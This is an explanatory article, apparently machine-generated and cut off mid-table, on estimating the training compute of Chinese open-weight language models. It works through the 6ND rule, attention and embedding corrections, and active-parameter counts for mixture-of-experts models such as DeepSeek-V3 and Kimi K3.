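# Estimating the training compute of Chinese AI models from released weights and token counts

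## What is being estimated and what Chinese developers publish

The training compute of an AI model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers use it to compare models from different years and countries, and some regulations apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount. Most developers do not publish it. Outsiders can still estimate it for many Chinese models, because companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release the finished model for anyone to download and often state how much text they trained it on.

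A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random values for these numbers and changes them in small steps until the predictions are good. Every step takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (Chips often do a multiplication and an addition together, which by convention counts as two FLOP.) FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.

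Most of the operations usually go into pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and developers reward the better ones.

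The compute used in pre-training depends mainly on the number of parameters that take part in processing each token (the active parameters, N) and the number of tokens the model processes (D). A rule of thumb, the 6ND rule, is that pre-training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. An analyst who knows N and D can therefore estimate the total without the developer's help.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 questions about pre-training. Only two releases met the strict standard for stating the compute of the final run, though some of the reports that failed it did give GPU-hours or a compute budget. The size of the training data, D, is public far more often than training compute, and 23 of the 27 open-weight releases in the sample stated it.

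*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of companies, found much the same. Of the 13 developers it scored, only IBM and Writer, a US firm that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run. DeepSeek disclosed how long its run took, what hardware it used, who provided that hardware and how the company divided its computing power internally, but not the run's total compute.

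According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can therefore often estimate a Chinese model's pre-training compute more precisely than that of its American rivals.

### What a release contains

"Open weights" means that anyone can download the trained parameters. "Open source" also implies substantial access to the training code and to the data, or at least to enough information to reproduce the work. None of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's sample came with training code that met the standard. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights but scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 for overall transparency in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

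A typical Chinese release has four parts, which bear on the estimate in different ways.

| Item | What it contains | What an analyst gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The trained parameters themselves | Total parameters |
| Configuration file | Number and size of layers, number of sub-networks and how many each token uses | Together with the weights, active parameters |
| Model card | A summary page with parameter counts, test scores and licence | Sometimes training tokens |
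| Technical report | Architecture, data and training stages | Often training tokens, occasionally hardware and GPU-hours |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026. One copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face consists of 96 weight files of about 17 gigabytes each, or about 1.6 terabytes in total. Kimi's model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, so the files use between four and five bits per parameter, which is consistent with the card's statement that the weights are in a four-bit format. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The card lists 93 layers, 896 experts, of which each token uses 16, and 104 billion active parameters.

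An analyst can check these parameter counts by adding up the parameters in each layer. For example, a fully connected layer that takes in 1,024 numbers and puts out 4,096 has 1,024 × 4,096 parameters, or about 4.2 million. *Estimation*, the methods page of the AI research institute Epoch AI, applies this method to the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The total is about 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million its developers reported.

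Nothing in the download directly records how many tokens a model was trained on. Training updates the same parameters repeatedly, so the weight files are as large after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion. The download also doesn't directly record which chips were used or how many experiments came before the training run, so an analyst depends on what the developer chooses to publish for all of this information.

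Developers differ in how much they disclose about training. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives a definite token count of 15.5 trillion for K3's predecessor, which has 32 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reached Hugging Face on 23 April 2026 according to NVIDIA (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and "more than 32T" tokens, a lower bound that is probably close to the actual count. The card describes several stages of post-training but gives no token count for any of them. It also omits total FLOPs, GPU-hours and the number of chips. K3's card has no token count, so D has to be found or estimated from other sources. NVIDIA, working from that card, lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed".

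Developers do not always publish all parts of a release together. When Kimi (2026) announced K3, customers could use it immediately through the company's own services, but the weights were to follow by 27 July and the training details were to come with the technical report. A developer may also disclose less about one model than it did about the previous one. Islam and Zaman scored six DeepSeek releases against 24 disclosure requirements. The earliest three each met 6, and the next three met 5, then 4, then 3.

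### FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars and chips

News reports often conflate four quantities: the number of operations in a training run, the chip time it took, the cost of that time, and the value of the chips the company owns. An invented example with small numbers shows how they differ.

Suppose a company trains a model with 1 billion parameters, all of them active, on 180 billion tokens, and does no post-training. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 1 billion × 180 billion, or 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOP. This estimate requires no information about hardware, but it assumes that the rule fits the model and that the company counted its tokens correctly.

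Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires knowing how fast the chips worked. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Training runs don't sustain the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. If 30% of the peak goes into useful operations (the model FLOP utilisation, or MFU), one chip performs 1.08 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP in an hour, so a run of 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOP takes 1,000 GPU-hours. This conversion adds assumptions about the type of chip, its number format and the utilisation.

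Converting GPU-hours to dollars requires a price. At a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 1,000 GPU-hours costs $2,000, whether or not the company rented the GPUs. DeepSeek calculated the few million dollars it reported for V3 and the $294,000 it reported for R1 this way, multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price.

The value of the company's chips cannot be calculated from the run. A cluster of 100 chips would finish the job in ten hours and then be free for other work. If the company had bought those chips at $25,000 apiece, it would own $2.5 million worth of hardware, 1,250 times the cost of the run. A company may also own no training chips. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, does all its research and development on rented cloud computers. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate datasets for models, for the computing power that AI companies rent or use, and for large GPU clusters.

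*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese companies get 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training and pay $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With these added assumptions, the same FLOP count for the invented run gives a cost between about $1,300 and $6,000. This is a good reason to state estimates in FLOP where possible and to be wary of a dollar figure given without its utilisation and price.

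### The final training run and everything before it

All the numbers so far are for the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced the released weights. Development compute is larger because it also includes small-scale trial runs, failed runs, training runs for models the company never released, and the compute used to generate training data.

Suppose the company in the invented case spends another 4,000 GPU-hours on such work before the run that succeeds. Development then takes 5,000 GPU-hours and costs $10,000, of which the final run accounts for a fifth. The final run's share of the operations is higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, as jobs crash and machines stand idle between them. If utilisation in the experiments was 15%, they used 2.16 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the final run made up a third of the 3.24 × 10²¹ FLOP total. The download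 would be the same whether the company had spent 40,000 GPU-hours on experiments or none.

The limited evidence from real companies is consistent with this. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The total spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from their filings to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly converted FLOP estimates to dollars using the steps above, so the percentages are subject to the same uncertainty about utilisation and price.

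IBM is one of the few companies to have broken down the cost of a single model. It told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Because the post-training figure includes experiments, final training accounted for between 20% and 40% of the total. Granite is a small model from a company with other businesses, so its proportions may not carry over to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

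### Who makes the estimates

Most published figures come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that began work in 2021. Its public database, *AI Models*, covers more than 3,500 machine learning models from 1950 onwards. It lists training compute, parameters and dataset size where staff could find or estimate them, and explains how they arrived at some entries. The *AI Index*, a yearly survey that journalists and officials use widely, takes its compute charts from this database, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm a figure.

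Other researchers make the same calculation. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, contains 6ND estimates for competing models, including 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, based on 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face. Where developers had not disclosed emissions or energy use, the researchers estimated FLOP and converted them into chip time and electricity, with an extra factor for restarts and debugging. Their total was about 60,000 ± 24,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent.

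Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure when there is one. Otherwise it can count operations from the model's architecture and data, as the 6ND rule does, or multiply chip time by peak speed and utilisation. When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers the first, because the second usually requires a guess at utilisation, which is typically between 30% and 50% for large runs. If neither is possible, its staff may infer compute from the model's test scores, which is much less precise.

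The main compute figure in each entry covers pre-training but not fine-tuning, which has a separate column, so it can understate the total compute used to train a model with heavy post-training. Each entry also has a confidence label, which gives the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. For a "Confident" estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the range is 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the estimate will usually be much closer to the true value than this range suggests if the developer states both N and D exactly.

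## Six operations per parameter per token

The 6 in the 6ND rule is the number of operations that training performs per parameter per token. Two are in the forward pass, in which the model reads text and predicts what comes next. The other four are in the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to change each parameter. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), a study mostly by OpenAI researchers of how performance improves with model size, data and compute.

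A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and most of its parameters are in matrices that turn one list into another. For example, the fully connected layer described earlier has 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and about 4.2 million parameters. To compute each output, the chip multiplies every input by a separate parameter and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The layer takes about 8.4 million FLOP per token, and a model with N parameters takes about 2N.

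After the forward pass, the software measures the error between the predictions and the tokens that actually came next. It then goes back through the layers and computes gradients, which estimate how much the error would change if a given number changed slightly. In each layer, it computes gradients for the parameters in order to update them. It also computes gradients for the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, because it needs these to continue backwards. Each of these two calculations is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so each takes 2 FLOP per parameter. For the example layer, the backward pass takes 16.8 million FLOP per token, and the two passes together take 25.2 million.

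For a model with N parameters, the forward and backward passes together take 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Generating text needs no backward pass and takes about 2N operations per token.

### A dense example: Qwen3-32B

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is a simple case because it is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a training set of about 36 trillion tokens but rounds the model's size to "32B". The model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, has the more exact figure of 32.8 billion. The size of the download agrees with the card: Qwen's repository on Hugging Face takes up 65.5 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter is room for about 32.8 billion. The estimate is then:

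6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training takes 6 FLOP per token for each of Qwen3-32B's 32.8 billion parameters, except those in the input embedding. The model has two embeddings, which are large tables with one row for every entry in its vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. At the input, the software copies out the row for each token, which takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts this step as 0 FLOP. At the output, the model multiplies its final list of numbers by the whole of the other table to score every possible next token, which takes the full 6 FLOP per parameter. According to the model card, Qwen3-32B has 31.2 billion parameters without the embeddings, so each table holds about 0.8 billion. Leaving out the input table lowers the estimate by about 2%, to 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

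Researchers disagree on whether N should include these tables. Kaplan and colleagues left out both. Google DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper, included both. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats this as one of the differences between the two studies. The choice matters most for small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's definition reduces N by 94% for a model with 5 million parameters but only by 8% for one with 900 million. For Qwen3-32B the reduction is 5%.

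### Attention between tokens

The largest computation the rule omits is part of attention, the step in which each token draws information from other tokens in the text. For every token, an attention layer produces a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The matrices that produce them are made of ordinary parameters, so 6ND counts the operations that use them. The model then multiplies the token's query by the keys of other tokens to score how relevant each one is, and adds up their values, weighted by the scores. These operations involve no parameters, so 6ND omits them.

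Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Multiplying a query by one key takes 2 FLOP for each number in the list, and adding in the corresponding value takes another 2. The length of the list is the head dimension, so the forward pass costs 4 × head dimension for every other token that a head looks at. The backward pass again costs twice as much, which brings the factor to 12:

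Attention FLOP per token ≈ 12 × layers × heads × head dimension × context length

Context length here means the length of the training sequences, which is often much shorter than the longest text the finished model can handle.

Language models let a token attend only to earlier tokens, because they would otherwise see the token they are supposed to predict. An average token has half of the sequence before it, so the factor falls from 12 to 6 if the software skips the other half. Published formulas differ on this factor. NVIDIA's *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti et al., 2022) counts every pair of tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the halved count because it is closer to good current practice. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also has a factor of 6, but it counts the multiplication of queries by keys over the whole sequence and leaves out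 the multiplication by the values. An analyst who takes a formula from one paper and a reported speed from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two on this term.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 64 query heads each. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the Qwen3 models, gives the head dimension as 128. At a context length of 4,096 tokens, the halved formula gives 12.9 billion FLOP per token for attention. The 6ND rule gives 197 billion per token, so attention adds between 6% and 7%.

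Kaplan and colleagues knew about this term but dropped it because it was small for most of their models, which they trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. For a Transformer of standard proportions, halved attention increases the 6ND figure by a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), so the error is larger for narrow models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* covers 16 models with between 5 million and 900 million parameters, and counting attention raises their effective size by 10% to 21%. The Chinchilla researchers counted every main operation in six models with up to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

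### DeepSeek-V3's FLOP per token

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test the correction on a large training run. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so N is its 37 billion active parameters, and the rule gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff about the model's hardware, gives a figure of about 250 billion at a context length of 4,096. The rule's estimate is therefore about 28 billion FLOP per token, or 11%, too low.

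A table of training speeds in the same paper lets us estimate how much compute attention uses. On 2,048 GPUs, V3 processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. Each GPU ran at 385 trillion FLOP/s counting attention only to earlier tokens, or 432 trillion counting all pairs. Multiplying each speed by the number of GPUs and the seconds in a day, then dividing by the tokens, gives 250 billion and 280 billion FLOP per token. The difference of about 30 billion must be the half of attention that the lower count leaves out. The half it includes is the same size, so subtracting another 30 billion from 250 billion leaves about 220 billion for everything else, which is almost exactly the figure the rule gives. Rounding the active parameters to 37 billion could account for the small remaining difference.

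DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model with the same type of attention, is a further check. It has 21 billion active parameters, so the rule gives 126 billion FLOP per token. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion, which is 29 billion more. The gap is about the same for V3, although V3 has three-quarters more active parameters. If 6 were simply too low a factor, the gap would have grown with N.

DeepSeek's comparison lists 394 billion FLOP per token for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. That is less than the 432 billion the rule gives, and attention should push the true figure higher still. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it arrived at its figure. This is a reason to be careful with its figures for other companies' models, but its V3 figure also follows from the measured training speed.

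### Longer contexts and cheaper attention

The parameter compute per token is the same at every context length, while the compute per token for ordinary attention rises in proportion to context length. The table below extends both examples to longer sequences. The Qwen3-32B figures come from the formula, and the DeepSeek-V3 figures are scaled up from the 30 billion FLOP at 4,096 tokens. All the figures include only attention to earlier tokens.

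| Context length | Qwen3-32B: attention per token | Qwen3-32B: total relative to 6N | DeepSeek-V3: attention per token | DeepSeek-V3: total relative to 6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 13 billion FLOP | 1.07 | 30 billion FLOP | 1.14 |
| 32,768 | 103 billion FLOP | 1.5 | 240 billion FLOP | 2.1 |
| 131,072 | 410 billion FLOP | 3.1 | 980 billion FLOP | 5.4 |

In sequences of 131,072 tokens, the simple rule would miss more than four-fifths of V3's compute per token. The error for a whole run depends on how many tokens the developer trained on at each length. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on "hundreds of billions" in sequences of 32,768. If the long stage had 500 billion tokens, attention added about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to Qwen3-32B's run, a tenth of it in the long stage. With this correction and the one for the input table, the total is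 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5% above the simple estimate. If Alibaba had used 32,768-token sequences throughout, attention would have added 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the simple estimate would have been about a third too low.

These figures assume that every token can attend to all earlier tokens in the sequence. Developers often pack several short documents into one sequence, and if they also block attention between documents, training takes less compute.

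In several newer Chinese models, attention compute rises more slowly with context length. A model with linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives an operation count proportional to sequence length, so the compute per token stays constant. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, for every layer of full attention. If Qwen3-32B had the same mix, the part of its attention compute that depends on context length would fall to a quarter. At 32,768 tokens, that part would be 26 billion FLOP instead of 103 billion, or 13% of the parameter compute instead of 52%. The linear layers would add a smaller, fixed amount.

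Sparse attention still compares tokens with one another but limits how many each token attends to. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods, used in different layers of the model. Some layers merge the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, and each token attends to a limited number of these entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry, and each token attends to all the entries. Some of the computation still grows with context length, because the model has to score all the merged entries before it can pick among them, but it grows much more slowly. According to DeepSeek, with a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations to generate a token as its predecessor V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

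For such models, the standard attention formula would greatly overstate the compute used on long sequences. An analyst has to use the configuration file to count each type of layer separately. The plain 6ND estimate is often more accurate for these designs than for a model with full attention at the same context length.

### Extra predictions, updates and repeated work

Some of the remaining omissions are operations that the model's design requires. DeepSeek-V3 has a multi-token prediction module, which trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. The module adds one layer to the main model's 61, which increases compute by a little under 2%. The second prediction also needs another multiplication by the output table, which could bring the total increase to around 4%. DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token seems to leave the module out, since parameters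 and attention already account for the whole figure. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same arrangement.

Normalisation (rescaling numbers to keep them in a workable range), biases and nonlinear functions also use some compute. *Don't be lazy* (2025) lists all three among the operations that 6ND leaves out, along with attention and embeddings. The first three are a tiny part of the total in a large model because they act on each number separately instead of multiplying it by a whole matrix.

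Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch, and batches in large runs contain millions of tokens. The added compute per token is therefore small, even with Muon, the compute-intensive update method that DeepSeek used for most of V4. Muon puts each matrix through ten rounds of matrix multiplication at every update. For the experts in V4-Pro, this takes roughly 150,000 FLOP per parameter, and it applies to all 1.6 trillion parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. With a batch of 50 million tokens, it would still add less than 2% to the run's compute.

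Recomputation can add much more. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and for a large model these may not fit in the chips' memory. The software can discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it does so for every layer, it runs the forward pass twice, and the total rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, an increase of a third. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a slowdown of 30% to 40% in their own training runs. They found they could recompute only the attention step, which uses a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, this saved 70% of the memory for activations and added less than 3% to the operations.

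Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish between model FLOP, the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, and hardware FLOP, which include any recomputation. The 6ND rule estimates model FLOP. This is the better basis for comparing models, since two companies that trained the same model on the same data could differ in hardware FLOP just because one had less memory. Some published formulas include recomputation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), which describes NVIDIA's widely used training software, gives a formula in its appendix that multiplies the forward pass by four instead of three because it assumes full recomputation. An analyst who used that formula for a model trained without recomputation would overestimate its compute by a third.

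### Number formats

Chips can store each number in a calculation in 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Multiplying two numbers counts as one FLOP in any of these formats, so the choice of format doesn't change the 6ND estimate.

The number format affects how long a training run takes and what it costs. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, and Nvidia's H100 and H800 have a peak speed about twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Switching from BF16 to FP8 would halve a run's GPU-hours and cost if the chips used the same share of their peak speed. Real savings are smaller because some steps still need more precise numbers and converting between formats takes time. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, after trials on two smaller models in which accuracy stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

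The number format therefore matters when an analyst estimates FLOP from GPU-hours. If the developer calculated utilisation from the BF16 peak, combining that figure with the FP8 peak would double the estimate. DeepSeek's utilisation figures for V3 use the BF16 peak, even though much of the arithmetic was in FP8.

An analyst could instead give less weight to operations on shorter numbers, since they need less hardware. Epoch AI does not do this in its database. One problem with weighting is that the total for a training run would depend on which generation of chips the analyst assumed. For example, DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in FP4 and multiplies them by FP8 numbers. On existing chips this has the same peak speed as multiplying two FP8 numbers, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

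DeepSeek uses a weighted count when it compares the compute used to generate text with different models. Its 27% figure for V4-Pro is in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", so part of the saving may come from lower-precision numbers rather than fewer operations. The figure can't serve as a correction factor for 6ND, which counts every operation equally.

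## Counting active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

The largest Chinese open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which makes N harder to count than for a dense model such as Qwen3-32B. Each Transformer layer has attention and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. These blocks usually hold most of a dense model's parameters. In a mixture of experts, multiple experts replace the single feed-forward block in most or all layers.

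### How a token reaches its experts

A small matrix in each layer, called the router, determines which experts process a token. It takes in the vector that represents the token and outputs one score per expert. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the next steps in the model built by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The software rescales the scores to add up to 1, then adds a correction to each, which rises for experts that have received too few tokens and falls for those that have received too many. Only the experts with the highest corrected scores process the token. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its uncorrected score and adds up the results.

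The backward pass also involves only the experts that processed the token. The other experts had no effect on the prediction, so the software has no gradients to compute for their parameters. Training therefore takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter that the token uses and none for the others. For example, the router in DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so each expert learns from one token in 32 on average.

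Other parts of the model process every token, including attention, the routers, any ordinary feed-forward blocks, and the output table. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the routers' scores. N is the total number of parameters in these always-active parts and in the experts that the routers pick for each token.

### Total parameters give the wrong answer

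Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card for a 2026 release, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. With the active count, the estimate is:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Using the total parameter count instead gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as much. Other mistakes in applying the 6ND rule are likely to be smaller. Leaving out attention, for example, made the DeepSeek-V3 estimate about 11% too low.

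Published listings sometimes confuse total and active parameters. ApX's *LongCat 2.0*, a page in an online model catalogue, has "1.6T" in the field for active parameters, although its description correctly gives 48 billion. Anyone who used the number in that field would overestimate the model's training compute.

A model with more total parameters can take less compute to train, as two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family show. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion total parameters, seven times as many as the dense Qwen3-32B, but only 22 billion are active (the "A22B" in its name). Alibaba trained both on about 36 trillion tokens, so Qwen3-235B-A22B took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than the 7.1 × 10²⁴ calculated earlier for Qwen3-32B.

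Counting the compute for attention between tokens narrows this gap a little. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers and Qwen3-32B has 64, with the same number and size of query heads per layer. At a context length of 4,096, this attention adds about 19 billion FLOP per token to the larger model and 13 billion to the smaller one. The totals are about 151 billion and 210 billion FLOP per token, so the larger model still uses at least 25% less compute per token.

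Total parameters affect how good a model is. Developers build mixtures of experts because adding experts can improve a model without adding much compute per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the flagship of its family, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability, and a model that took more compute may be weaker than one that took less. Total parameters also determine how much memory a model needs and how developers spread it across chips, which affects GPU-hours. In the 6ND estimate of training operations, however, N includes only the active parameters.

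### DeepSeek-V3 from its configuration file

Developers usually state the active count, but an analyst can also work it out from the configuration file that comes with the weights. DeepSeek-V3's file lists 61 layers. The first three are dense and the other 58 have experts. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers.

An expert in V3 consists of three matrices that connect these 7,168 numbers with an inner list of 2,048, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44.0 million. Each token uses nine experts per layer, made up of one shared expert and the eight that the router picks. The feed-forward block in each of the three dense layers has the same structure, but its inner list has 18,432 numbers, so it has 396 million parameters.

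Attention parameters take more steps to count because V3 compresses its queries, keys and values. In each layer, one matrix reduces the 7,168 numbers to 1,536 and a second expands these into queries for 128 heads. Together they have 48.8 million parameters. Another pair, with 20.9 million, compresses to a much shorter list and expands it into keys and values. The last matrix combines the results from all the heads and has 117.4 million, so attention has about 187 million parameters per layer.

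| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Calculation | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58 layers × 9 experts × 44.0 million | 23.0 billion |
| Dense feed-forward blocks | 3 layers × 396 million | 1.2 billion |
| Attention | 61 layers × 187 million | 11.4 billion |
| Input embedding and output table | 2 × 129,280 vocabulary entries × 7,168 | 1.9 billion |
| Routers | 58 layers × 256 experts × 7,168 | 0.1 billion |
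| Total | | 37.6 billion |

An analyst can get total parameters from the same file by counting all 257 experts per layer instead of nine. This gives 656 billion parameters in the experts and 671 billion in the whole model, matching the total DeepSeek reports. The comparison helps check the active count, since an error in expert size would change the total by many billions.

The sum of 37.6 billion is slightly more than DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion. Half of the 1.9 billion parameters in the two tables belong to the input embedding, which requires no arithmetic. Excluding them gives 36.6 billion, which rounds to 37 billion. This count also fits the training speeds in the previous section better, since they implied about 220 billion FLOP per token for everything except attention between tokens, and 6 × 36.6 billion is about 220 billion.

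### Which embeddings count

Kaplan and colleagues' definition of N excludes both tables, while the Chinchilla definition and the headline sizes of the Qwen3 models include both. Moonshot's published count for Kimi K3 excludes only the input embedding (see the sum of its parts below). Excluding only the input embedding suits the 6ND rule best.

Whether the count includes the input embedding makes little difference for a very large model. Leaving it out lowers the count by 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and by about 1% for Kimi K3. The choice matters much more for a model with a large share of its parameters in embeddings. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a Meituan model with 68.5 billion total parameters, of which more than 30 billion are in embeddings and only about 3 billion are active. Counting all the embeddings as active would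 overestimate its training compute about elevenfold.

### How outsiders underestimated Kimi K3

Kimi K3 tested whether outsiders could estimate N before they had the weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Kimi's announcement gave 2.8 trillion total parameters and described the model as "effectively activating 16 out of 896 experts", but did not give the number of active parameters.

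The obvious shortcut for estimating Kimi K3's active parameters was to multiply its 2.8 trillion total parameters by the fraction of experts active, 16 out of 896, which gives 50 billion. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave "an estimated 50 billion" active parameters and noted that Moonshot had not disclosed the actual number. Some outsiders raised the estimate to about 65 billion because the model must also have parameters outside the experts. They thought shared experts might add another 6 billion.

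Kimi reported 104.2 billion active parameters out of a total of 2.78 trillion in the technical report released with the weights. The first estimate was too low by a factor of 2.1 and the second by a factor of 1.6.

The configuration values that SemiAnalysis lists show where the missing parameters were. Adding up the parts in the same way as for DeepSeek-V3 gives:

| Part of Kimi K3 | In the whole model (billions) | Active for each token (billions) |
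|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 48.6 |
| Attention | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Shared experts | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Matrices leading into and out of the routed experts | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Output table, one dense block and routers | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Input embedding | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 2,779.5 | 104.2 |

The expert ratio applies only to the first row. The shortcut gave nearly the right number for the routed experts, 50 billion instead of 48.6 billion, but left out almost everything else. Parameters outside the routed experts make up 2% of the total but 53% of the active parameters.

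Engineers at Applied Compute, which adapted its software to train K3 further, found the same split. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that only the routed experts are in a low-precision format and that they make up about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters, or 47%.

Attention accounts for most of the shortfall. K3 has 93 layers, and 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each of these layers has five large matrices with dimensions of 7,168 and 12,288, or about 440 million parameters in total. DeepSeek-V3 has only 187 million attention parameters per layer, largely because it compresses its queries, keys and values. Linear attention saves compute on long sequences, but K3's version has more parameters, and the model uses all of them for every token.

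The shared experts were also larger than outsiders had guessed. The figure of 6 billion follows if shared and routed experts are the same size, but K3's routed experts work on a compressed version of the token, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. The shared experts work on the full version, so each has twice as many parameters. The compression also requires one extra matrix before the routed experts and another after them, which add 4.7 billion parameters that the expert ratio also leaves out.

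If T is the total number of parameters, S is the number that every token uses and r is the share of routed experts that the router picks, then, ignoring the input embedding:

N = S + r × (T − S)

An announcement like K3's gives T and r but not S. Since S can't be negative, N must be at least r × T. The 50 billion figure that outsiders treated as an estimate was therefore a lower bound. This bound covers a smaller share of N in sparser models, because a smaller r reduces the routed experts' contribution but doesn't change S.

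Earlier models could have warned them. The next table applies the same shortcut to three models whose configuration files were already public.

| Model | Routed experts used | Shortcut (billions) | Published active count (billions) | Published count relative to shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
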